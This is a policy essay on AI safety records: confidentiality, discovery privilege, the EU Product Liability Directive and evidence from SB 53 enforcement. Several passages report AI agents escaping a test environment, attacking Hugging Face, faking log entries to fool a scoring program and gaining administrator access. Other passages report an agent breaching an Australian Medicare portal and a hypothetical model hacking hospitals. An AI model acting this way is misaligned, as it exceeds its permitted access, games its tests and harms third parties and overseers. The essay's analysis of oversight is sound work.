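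Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its assessment. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic's public wording is some evidence of independence, but the point about authority still holds because Anthropic could end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding, whereas a developer that stopped its Illinois audits would face a penalty. However, METR interviewed staff about a subject that no statute required Anthropic to have audited.

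Anthropic has since expanded the arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

### How much access to allow

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues for limits on access because some safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The first concern is a compelling reason to restrict access to a transcript in which Birch helps someone break into a hospital's computers. The second is harder to judge because keeping a training method secret protects the developer's revenue but may also slow a dangerous race between developers. Outsiders can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction because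 they can't read the redacted passage.

Trade secrecy and security are mainly arguments against publishing the records. They are weaker arguments against letting a regulator inspect them, since a trade secret keeps its value if officials read it in confidence. But giving the regulator copies creates more opportunities for theft, and a state office may be easier to hack than a frontier developer.

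On-site reading would reduce that risk. A law could let officials read the full file on the developer's premises, take notes and leave the sensitive documents there. They could also record a hash of each document, which would let them check years later that the version the company produced was the one they had read. The law would also need to require the company to keep the documents. For the public version, lawmakers could copy METR's terms and require evaluators to disclose whether their conclusions depend on hidden evidence.

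Access is also of little use to someone who can't interpret the records. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests alongside access. Even experts may disagree about what the records show. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team with the same access might have reached a different figure. This is a good reason to let more than one outside group read the same files.

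## Legal protection of safety records from courts and the public

Journalists, competitors and people suing a developer may want to read the same records that regulators and auditors inspect. A law can keep a record from them in three ways:

- a public-records exemption lets a government office refuse to release its copy to someone who requests it under a freedom of information law;
- a discovery shield lets a company refuse to hand over the record in discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence in a lawsuit;
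- an evidence bar stops a court from accepting the record as proof of fault, even if the other side already has it.

A law can grant one of these protections without the others. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, for example, only restricts what can be used as evidence in court. If Birch's developer strengthened its filter after an attack, the victims' lawyers could obtain the engineers' messages about the new filter, but they normally couldn't use the change itself to prove that the old filter was defective.

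The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois protect safety records only by exempting them from disclosure under public-records laws. The EU AI Act requires officials to keep the information they receive confidential. None of these laws protects safety records from discovery in lawsuits or bars their use as evidence.

### What officials must keep confidential

Section 22757.13(f) of California's code exempts three kinds of report from the state's Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents, reports on catastrophic risks from internal use, and whistleblower reports from employees who manage these risks. The state constitution requires lawmakers to justify such limits on public access, and the Legislature said that publishing these reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That justification is convincing while a reported flaw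 remains unfixed, but less so years after the developer has fixed it, and the exemption has no end date.

New York's equivalent exemption, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting*, covers incident reports and reports on internal use. It still applies if the state's AI office passes a report to another government body. However, a New York statute can't change the records laws of other states or the federal government. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Someone refused a report in New York could then request it from a state with a weaker exemption, unless the platform's rules prevented it.

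Illinois exempts the same three kinds of report as California, as well as the audit material that the state receives. The public will get annual summaries of incidents, without developers' names, instead of the individual reports. These summaries will start in 2027 in California, in 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, recommends categories broad enough that each contains a sufficient number of reports. But the laws cover so few developers that a state might receive only two reports in a year, and any category broad enough to hide which developers they involved would then be uninformative.

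In the EU, Article 53(7) of the AI Act applies the confidentiality rules of *Article 78* to everything authorities obtain from a model provider under Article 53. These rules bind the Commission, national authorities, notified bodies and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must all protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as investigations and public security. *Recital 167* gives the purpose as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities.

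Article 78 also requires authorities to request only the data that is strictly necessary for their work and to delete it once they no longer need it. The AI Office may therefore have deleted its copy of the developer's file by the time an investigator wants to compare the two in 2034.

These confidentiality rules are less absolute than California's exemption. They don't override duties to provide information under national criminal law, and they don't protect trade secrets in certain cases, such as when someone reveals misconduct in the public interest. People can also ask the Commission for documents under the EU's general access rules. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

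Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, explain that the Act directs sensitive information to narrower audiences bound by confidentiality. This arrangement depends on companies claiming secrecy honestly. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can obstruct the Act's transparency duties by claiming that a system's basic functions are proprietary.

### The company's own copy

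Suppose the June 2027 attack is much worse than in the earlier example. Birch agents acting without human oversight attack several hospitals, and 60 patients are seriously injured. The developer reports the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. A newspaper requests the report, and the Office refuses. One of the patients then sues the developer and requests the developer's copy of the report, along with the drafts and the transcripts of the 200 hacking tests.

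The developer can't use the exemption to refuse discovery, because the Public Records Act governs public bodies, not companies. SB 53 also expressly preserves rights and remedies under existing law, which include discovery. The patient could also seek the text the developer redacted from Birch's transparency report, because the developer must keep that text for five years.

The New York State Senate's *Section 2805-M Confidentiality* exempts hospitals' quality reviews and incident reports from both the public-records law and the state's discovery rules. People who attend a review committee can't be forced to testify about it, although the law doesn't protect statements by someone who is a party to a lawsuit over the matter under review. The frontier AI law mentions the public-records law but not discovery. Because New York's lawmakers expressly gave hospitals protection from discovery, a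 court would have little reason to read the same protection into the frontier AI law.

Birch's developer could still ask the court for a protective order, which might let the patient's lawyers and experts read the transcripts but forbid them to publish anything. It could also claim ordinary legal privilege, which protects confidential legal advice and documents prepared for litigation. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* (Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke) describes lawyers taking part in hands-on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

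A lawyer's involvement doesn't by itself make a safety test privileged. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on the cause of a data breach. Lawyers had directed the work, but the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. Birch's developer has to test the model before release whether or not it expects a lawsuit, so its test results would be hard to protect by involving lawyers. Privilege also covers communications, not the underlying facts, so an engineer would still have to answer a question about how many attempts succeeded.

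### Protection in medicine, aviation and cybersecurity

American hospitals have one of the broadest protections, because the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives "patient safety work product" all three kinds of protection. A hospital creates work product mainly by analysing errors for a patient safety organisation, an outside body that studies errors across many hospitals. If a nurse sets an infusion pump ten times too fast, the Act protects the hospital's analysis of why the pump's screen confused her. It doesn't protect the patient's medical record or other original records, so the patient can still prove the dose.

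The federal protection for patient safety records generally doesn't cover records that another law requires. The Department of Health and Human Services said so in guidance in 2016, and Florida's Supreme Court refused in 2017 to protect incident reports that hospitals had to produce under state law. A similar rule for AI would leave a developer's statutory reports open to discovery and protect only the further analysis it chose to do.

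Federal law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents, from publishing cockpit voice recordings, though it can release relevant parts of the transcript. A party to a lawsuit can obtain the recording only if a judge reviews it privately and finds that the party needs it for a fair trial. No one can use the NTSB's accident reports, which include its conclusions about the cause, in a suit for damages. Victims can still use its investigators' factual reports, which give an independent account of what happened.

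Pilots and air traffic controllers can also report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees not to use these reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents and crimes. Many airlines run similar programmes, and federal law restricts the FAA from releasing the reports it receives from them. That restriction didn't protect Comair's own copies after one of its flights crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 and killed 49 people. In 2008 a federal court refused to recognise a privilege for the airline's reports, although another federal court had recognised a limited one in 1997 after a different crash.

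The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gives all three protections to companies' reports of cyberattacks to the federal government. It also protects material that a company creates solely to prepare a report. Server logs and emails that already existed can still be obtained in discovery.

Without such a statute, a company may claim a "self-critical analysis" privilege, which some judges have created for candid internal reviews. A federal court in Washington, DC, recognised the privilege in 1970 for a hospital's staff meetings about a patient's death. Many later courts have rejected or narrowed it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews from before an accident, reasoning that companies have many reasons to carry them out even without the privilege.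 California's own courts can't create new privileges, because state law leaves that to the legislature. Birch's pre-release review would probably not qualify for protection in federal or California courts.

### Did protection increase reporting?

In 2001, Denmark made reports of aviation incidents confidential and largely protected the people who filed them from punishment. *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (Nørbjerg, 2003) says that the number of reports rose from about 15 a year to 980. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose only from about 15 to between 40 and 50, so most of the increase concerned less serious events. Denmark also made it an offence not to report, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to the protection.

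NASA's programme has received more than two million reports since 1976. The FAA had tried to collect such reports itself in 1975, but pilots didn't trust the agency that could penalise them, so the FAA handed the task to NASA. This suggests that a promise not to punish works better when someone other than the enforcer receives the report. But the number of reports doesn't show how many pilots would have reported without the promise.

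Evidence from hospitals is less encouraging. The US health department's inspector general (2012) reviewed hospital stays from October 2008 and found that staff had failed to report about 86% of harmful events to their hospitals' incident systems. The 2005 Act was not yet fully in operation, but nearly every state already protected hospitals' internal reviews to some degree. The inspectors partly blamed confusion about what counted as patient harm, which legal privilege does not resolve.

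The European rules on aviation incidents make reporting mandatory, require fair treatment of the people who report, and provide for removing their names. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the rules as proof that reporting can be mandatory without being punitive. Like the Danish figures, they are mainly evidence for protecting individual staff from punishment. They are much weaker evidence for protecting a company from a lawsuit by someone it has injured.

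### Proposals for AI safety records

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) included an early proposal for avoiding the courts altogether, in which developers could disclose incidents anonymously to a trusted third party as long as the law didn't require reporting. Anonymity could work for a common type of failure, but an attack on several hospitals that was already in the news would be hard to disguise.

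Later proposals add legal protection. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that reporting of harmful events might work better with safe harbours, which limit the penalties a company risks by reporting. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to separate incident reporting under the EU AI Act from liability and to create independent investigation authorities. It warns that if the same bodies operate, regulate and investigate, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators to politicise them.

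Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the most complete proposal in Congress. It would exempt developers' reports to the Commerce Department from public-records laws, shield them from discovery and bar their use as evidence against the developer. The last two protections would also cover material created "for the sole purpose" of preparing or submitting a report. Federal, state and local governments could not use the submitted information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, but they could use it to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty.

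If the bill applied to Birch, the 60 patients would find some records closed and others open:

| Record | Could the patients obtain it from the developer in a suit against it? |
|---|---|
| Report to the Commerce Department | No |
| Notes that staff wrote only to prepare the report | No |
| Transcripts of the 200 hacking tests | Yes |
| Release committee's decision record from February | Yes |
| Analysis of the attack that engineers also used to repair the filter | Probably |

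In the last row, a developer that wants to keep its best analysis of the attack secret has an incentive to write it only for the government and tell its engineers as little as possible about it. That would make the next attack more likely.

The limit on enforcement could also cause disputes. The bill preserves liability that someone can establish with independent information. If California's Attorney General first learned from a report that the developer had broken its own framework, the developer could argue that everything the state found afterwards came from the report. Congress could prevent this by stating that an existing record obtained by subpoena counts as independent evidence.

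The July version of the FRONTIER Act is much more limited. It would exempt outside verifiers' assessments and supporting material from federal public-records requests. It would also protect licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Its verification section doesn't shield the developer's own records from discovery.

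Two other proposals would offer legal protection without keeping safety records secret. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harm unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. People harmed by a developer's carelessness could therefore lose their case even with full access to its records. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes an open letter from March 2024, with over 350 signatories, that called for a safe harbour for outside researchers who test AI models. This would produce more independent evidence without restricting access to the developer's own.

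### The argument for a privilege

Supporters of a discovery shield and an evidence bar for AI safety records rely on three claims:

1. Fear of liability stops people from writing down safety problems.
2. Legal protection would make them write more.
3. The safety gained from the extra records would outweigh the loss to victims who can't use them.

There is good evidence that fear of liability affects what people write. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to cyberattacks. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and restricted who could read the investigators' findings, so that a court would not later order the company to disclose them. The head of safety at Birch's developer could easily receive similar advice.

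But liability is only one reason companies stay silent. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* emphasises reputation, especially when a company can't trust its competitors to share their incidents too. Lawsuits can also encourage good records. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues from case studies in four industries that transparency reduces responsible developers' exposure to liability. If the release committee had weighed the evidence on Birch, its decision record would help the defence. A record showing that a company had ignored a clear warning would hurt it, so the argument that fear of liability keeps companies silent is strongest for those whose records victims most need.

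A privilege might not restore candour. The US Supreme Court said in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that an uncertain privilege "is little better than no privilege at all". The "sole purpose" test in Moran's bill creates such uncertainty, because staff often can't know in advance how the company will use a document. Lawmakers also can't promise that protection will last. The FDA, for example, ended its exemption for device makers' audit reports and began to allow inspectors to read old ones. And a privilege wouldn't stop a manager from punishing an employee who wrote an unwelcome objection.

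A legal duty to write a decision record, with a penalty for a missing one, would make the privilege less necessary because the committee would have to produce something even without it. The privilege could then only make the record more candid. That might still be valuable, since a short, honest record is more useful than a longer one filled with boilerplate.

Whether the benefit of protecting records outweighs the loss to victims depends largely on who uses the extra records. Suppose, for illustration, that staff have 100 serious objections to releases in a year. Without protection, they write down 40, and victims can obtain all of them. With protection, they write down 70, and victims can obtain none. The company and its regulator gain 30 written objections, while victims lose access to 40. Protection is worthwhile only if someone acts on the additional 30 and prevents enough harm to outweigh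 the victims' loss.

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that specialist investigators in aviation produce detailed public records, whereas AI incident databases have no comparable investigators behind them. Victims of an air crash can rely on the NTSB's factual findings even if they never hear the cockpit recording. The 60 patients would have no such findings to rely on, and no frontier AI law would provide any.

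Lawsuits also produce safety information. Schwartz (2013), in *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform*, surveyed and interviewed hospital staff who manage risk and safety, and found that malpractice suits had revealed errors and weaknesses that the hospitals' own reporting systems had missed. A broad legal privilege for AI safety records could close off that source of information before a better one exists.

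The case for a broad privilege is therefore weak at present. A narrower law could protect employees who report problems and shield the analysis that a company writes for an independent investigator after an incident. It should leave test results and pre-release decision records open to discovery, because they show what the company knew before it released the model. Lawmakers could copy the rule on cockpit recordings and let a judge release the protected analysis when a victim can't otherwise get a fair trial.

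### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has moved in the opposite direction by making it easier for injured people to obtain a company's records. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Birch's release in March 2027 would come after that date. The directive covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

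Under the Directive, a claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Only individuals can claim. They can recover for death, injury, damage to property unless they use it solely for work, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. A patient injured in the attack could sue, but a hospital could not recover its own losses, and an applicant whom a hiring tool had unfairly rejected could not recover either.

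Article 9 of the Directive requires courts to order disclosure once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and must protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document. This is a larger change than it would be in the United States, because many European legal systems traditionally give claimants little access to the other side's files.

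Suppose a French patient shows from hospital logs that Birch carried out the attack, and an expert explains that users could easily get around its filter. If the court orders the developer to disclose the 200 transcripts and the committee's decision record, and the developer refuses, Article 10 requires the court to presume that Birch was defective. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, but it would have to either produce the records or argue without them.

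The patient would still have to show that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity makes that excessively difficult, the court must presume the causal link once the patient shows that it is likely. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. According to the Directive's recitals, this rule covers products that can't log their operation as the law requires, so a missing event log could help the patient win.

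The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the company's disposal. If Birch's developer had lawfully deleted the transcripts before the attack, it could argue that it was withholding nothing, and the presumption that follows from refusing disclosure would probably not apply. The patient might then argue that the missing transcripts made the defect excessively difficult to prove, but would still need to show that a defect was likely. A retention duty therefore makes the disclosure rule much more useful.

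The Directive doesn't help people whose claims depend on proving a developer's fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have given them similar rights to evidence about high-risk systems, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

If Congress passed Moran's bill, the two approaches could conflict. An American court would have to keep the developer's incident report out of a suit against the developer, but the bill couldn't bind a court in Paris. The Paris court could order the developer to disclose the report, and could presume that Birch was defective if the developer cited its American privilege and refused.

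## Evidence on whether record duties work

Disclosure rules like those in the EU's Product Liability Directive help an injured person only if the company wrote accurate records and kept them. Record duties can fail because companies don't produce the required documents, because the documents are inaccurate or incomplete, or because the documents neither change how the company behaves nor help anyone find out later what happened. There is reasonable evidence on whether AI developers produce documents, and much less on whether the documents are accurate. Evidence on the documents' effects comes mostly from two incidents in the summer of 2026 and from other fields.

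### Do developers produce the documents?

Leading developers were writing many of these documents before any law required them. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), by Lily Stelling, Mick Yang and colleagues, compares the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the draft's safety measures, the paper cites relevant passages from at least five companies. It does not assess legal compliance, and the passages don't show whether staff followed the practices described.

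The documents also vary in quality. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The companies generally failed to set numerical limits on the risk they would accept, or to say what capabilities would make them pause development. The criteria were demanding, since even a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%.

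In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. That December, Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues published the third Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing and their models' effects after release.

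The researchers had changed the indicators and added new companies, so the fall in scores doesn't show that every developer became more secretive. The index also measures only public disclosure, so a company could send the AI Office everything the EU requires and still score badly.

The laws' effect is hard to separate from what companies would have done anyway. CSIS describes the current consensus on frontier rules as a "coevolution between governments and companies". A developer that publishes a framework in 2026 might have done so without SB 53, although the law now makes the framework harder to abandon.

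### Alleged breaches of California's law

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation came less than six weeks after the law took effect and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that this was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

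OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. It conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found no ambiguity in the same documents.

Both documents were public, so outsiders could argue about the wording, but they couldn't determine whether the model had the relevant ability. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for that ability and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts. An investigator would need the test results and a record of the experts' reasoning.

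The second accusation, in September, concerned risk tiers missing from OpenAI's model reports. In May, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which contains risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company committed to assigning every new model a tier in each category. Its reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. They used the company's older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't assess loss of control.

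OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. This is a weak answer to the complaint, because SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI never assigned the tiers or assigned them without publishing them. Dated internal assessments would show which happened, but SB 53 doesn't require companies to keep them.

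California's Attorney General declined in February to confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed either accusation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and the two accusations fit that prediction. A watchdog can notice that a published report lacks a promised section but usually can't detect a false figure. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly criticizes the law for providing "disclosure of intentions" instead of verified compliance.

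### What investigators learned about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has said it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it, days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The agents' transcripts, which record their actions and reasoning, therefore didn't help OpenAI stop the attack, but they were much more useful afterwards.

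Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted on an unauthorised message board.

| Question | What the records showed | What remained uncertain |
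|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack | Whether the data omitted a few agents |
| When did it happen? | The main steps from 8 to 13 July | The exact time of most actions |
| Why did they do it? | Mainly to learn how an automated program scored their test | How training had produced this behaviour |
| Did they hide their actions? | About 7% of transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small experiments | Whether subtler fakes escaped notice |

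The investigators' first set of about 285 transcripts was incomplete. After they pointed this out, OpenAI supplied a broader, overlapping set of 1,196. The investigators then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A regulator could use the same method when two separate sets of records describe the same events.

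Many transcripts had small gaps, partly because the agents' software environments had been reset. The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact timestamps from OpenAI. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted the message board, and OpenAI copied the board a day later. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out. Developers should therefore store logs of AI agents where the agents can't change them.

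The volume of material created another weakness. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The investigators saw no sign that the agents had lied, but weren't confident they would have detected any lies.

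OpenAI also limited the investigation to certain dates and seven questions. These limits excluded earlier incidents during training, a later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and whether the company's safeguards were adequate. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The published findings therefore cover what the agents did in far more detail than what OpenAI's managers knew when they allowed the test.

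This is good evidence that detailed logs help an inquiry, but it doesn't show that legal duties produce such logs, because none of the frontier laws required OpenAI to keep these transcripts. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

### What California learned

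California's incident-reporting rule did not cover the attack, which the state said fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Late amendments had limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Without harm, the rule covers only certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. The agents did fake entries, but in the cases METR saw, they did so to fool the scoring program, not OpenAI's staff.

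State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August it called for the law to go further, according to Fortune (2026). One expert suggested that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

The Attorney General used subpoenas instead, then sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". It also says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The suit accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing the state's investigations, according to *California sues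 OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are accurate, three invited researchers saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts, while a state with subpoena power received a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI had agreed to METR's questions in advance and could redact METR's report, whereas the state could use in court whatever it found. A legal right to records may therefore produce less information than voluntary access, at least until a judge enforces it.

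### The Medicare breach

In June, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament:

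| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team notices the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and other central bodies have learned of the breach | 92 |

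Australia's Prime Minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The longest delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach, which it found by going back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If OpenAI had deleted those records after 30 days, it might never have found the breach.

Incident-reporting deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, so they would have shortened only the 29 days between 12 August and 10 September. Under a 72-hour limit, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August. But the American state laws would probably not have applied, because the breach injured nobody. To shorten the first 54 days, a law would have to require companies to review their agents' logs promptly as well as keep them.

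Australian officials' messages also let the public see that the email sat unnoticed for a day and a half and took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. A decision record at OpenAI could similarly show who knew about the breach in August and why the company waited until September to report it.

### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

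In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The investigators found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law applies only if a tool plays a large enough part in an employment decision, and employers judge that for themselves, so an outsider who finds no audit report can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or exempt from it.

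Enforcement was also weak. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Frontier developers would find it harder to avoid their duties unnoticed, because there are few such developers, the thresholds for computing and revenue are fairly objective, and New York State will publish a list of those that register. The city's experience is more relevant to the judgements that frontier laws leave to companies, such as which decisions are "key" under the EU Code, or whether a change to a model is substantial enough to need a new report. It also suggests that regulators need staff who can recognise a missing or inadequate document.

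### Internal controls at listed companies

Companies have reported on themselves for longer under American financial law. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of listed companies have had to assess their internal controls, the procedures that keep the accounts accurate. Larger companies also need an outside auditor's opinion on those controls.

Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only about a third had disclosed the weaknesses while the accounts were wrong. An AI developer's signed report on its safety procedures could be similarly unreliable, even with a legal penalty for false statements.

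Outside checking seems to help. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) studied small companies that were exempt from the auditor's opinion between 2007 and 2014. They estimated that the exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees, but that some companies failed to disclose weak controls and earned $719 million less because they didn't fix them. Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues (2008) found that companies produced more reliable accounts after fixing weaknesses, when an auditor had confirmed the repair.

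These findings support annual outside audits, like the one in Illinois, more than self-reporting. They apply only partly to AI developers, because accountants have detailed standards and researchers can compare thousands of companies. Accounting errors also tend to surface when a company corrects its figures. A developer that underestimates a model's hacking ability may never have to publish a correction, so false safety reports would be much harder to count.

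### What compliance costs

The best-known European cost estimate comes from a 2021 study that Andrea Renda and colleagues prepared for the European Commission. They estimated that documentation and record-keeping would add about €4,400, or 2.6%, to the cost of a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop. A company without a quality management system would need another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. The estimates were based on early proposals for the AI Act and ordinary business software, so they give little idea of what a frontier developer would spend.

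Outside audits can cost more. In a 2009 study by Securities and Exchange Commission staff, companies that needed an auditor's opinion on their internal controls reported spending an average of about $2.3 million a year to comply with the rules, down from $2.9 million before regulators simplified the requirements in 2007.

A frontier developer could afford even a large records team. If Birch's imaginary developer employed 15 people on records at $400,000 each, it would spend $6 million a year, or 0.75% of its $800 million revenue. Reading the records can be expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in its six-day investigation, so a state office that received similar files would need a substantial budget to use them.

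### Paper compliance

Critics fear that companies will produce documents that satisfy the law without improving safety. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that reports could become "a mere administrative formality". Its example is the quarterly summary of risks from internal use, which companies must file even when nothing has changed. It argues that the summaries would be useful only if the state analysed them and shared what it learned.

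Events in 2026 partly support this criticism. OpenAI published a framework with risk tiers, then released models without publishing their tiers, apparently without penalty. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that SB 53 requires, at minimum, little more than that a company adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it.

Even imperfect documents limit what a company can claim later. The Midas Project could make a specific accusation because OpenAI had named four categories and three tiers. California's complaint relies on OpenAI's public assurances that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, and alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. Without those statements, the state would have had to argue about what a reasonable developer should have done. METR could criticise the wording of Anthropic's public risk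 report because it was able to compare the report with a private version.

In their report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues make the more modest argument for SB 53 that it should generate evidence for better policies later. The law can't do that if it excludes the most informative incidents, as it did in July, or if companies stop making commitments that outsiders can check. The two public accusations give developers' lawyers another reason to keep specific promises out of frameworks. The next round of frameworks should help show whether outside scrutiny is making the records better or vaguer.
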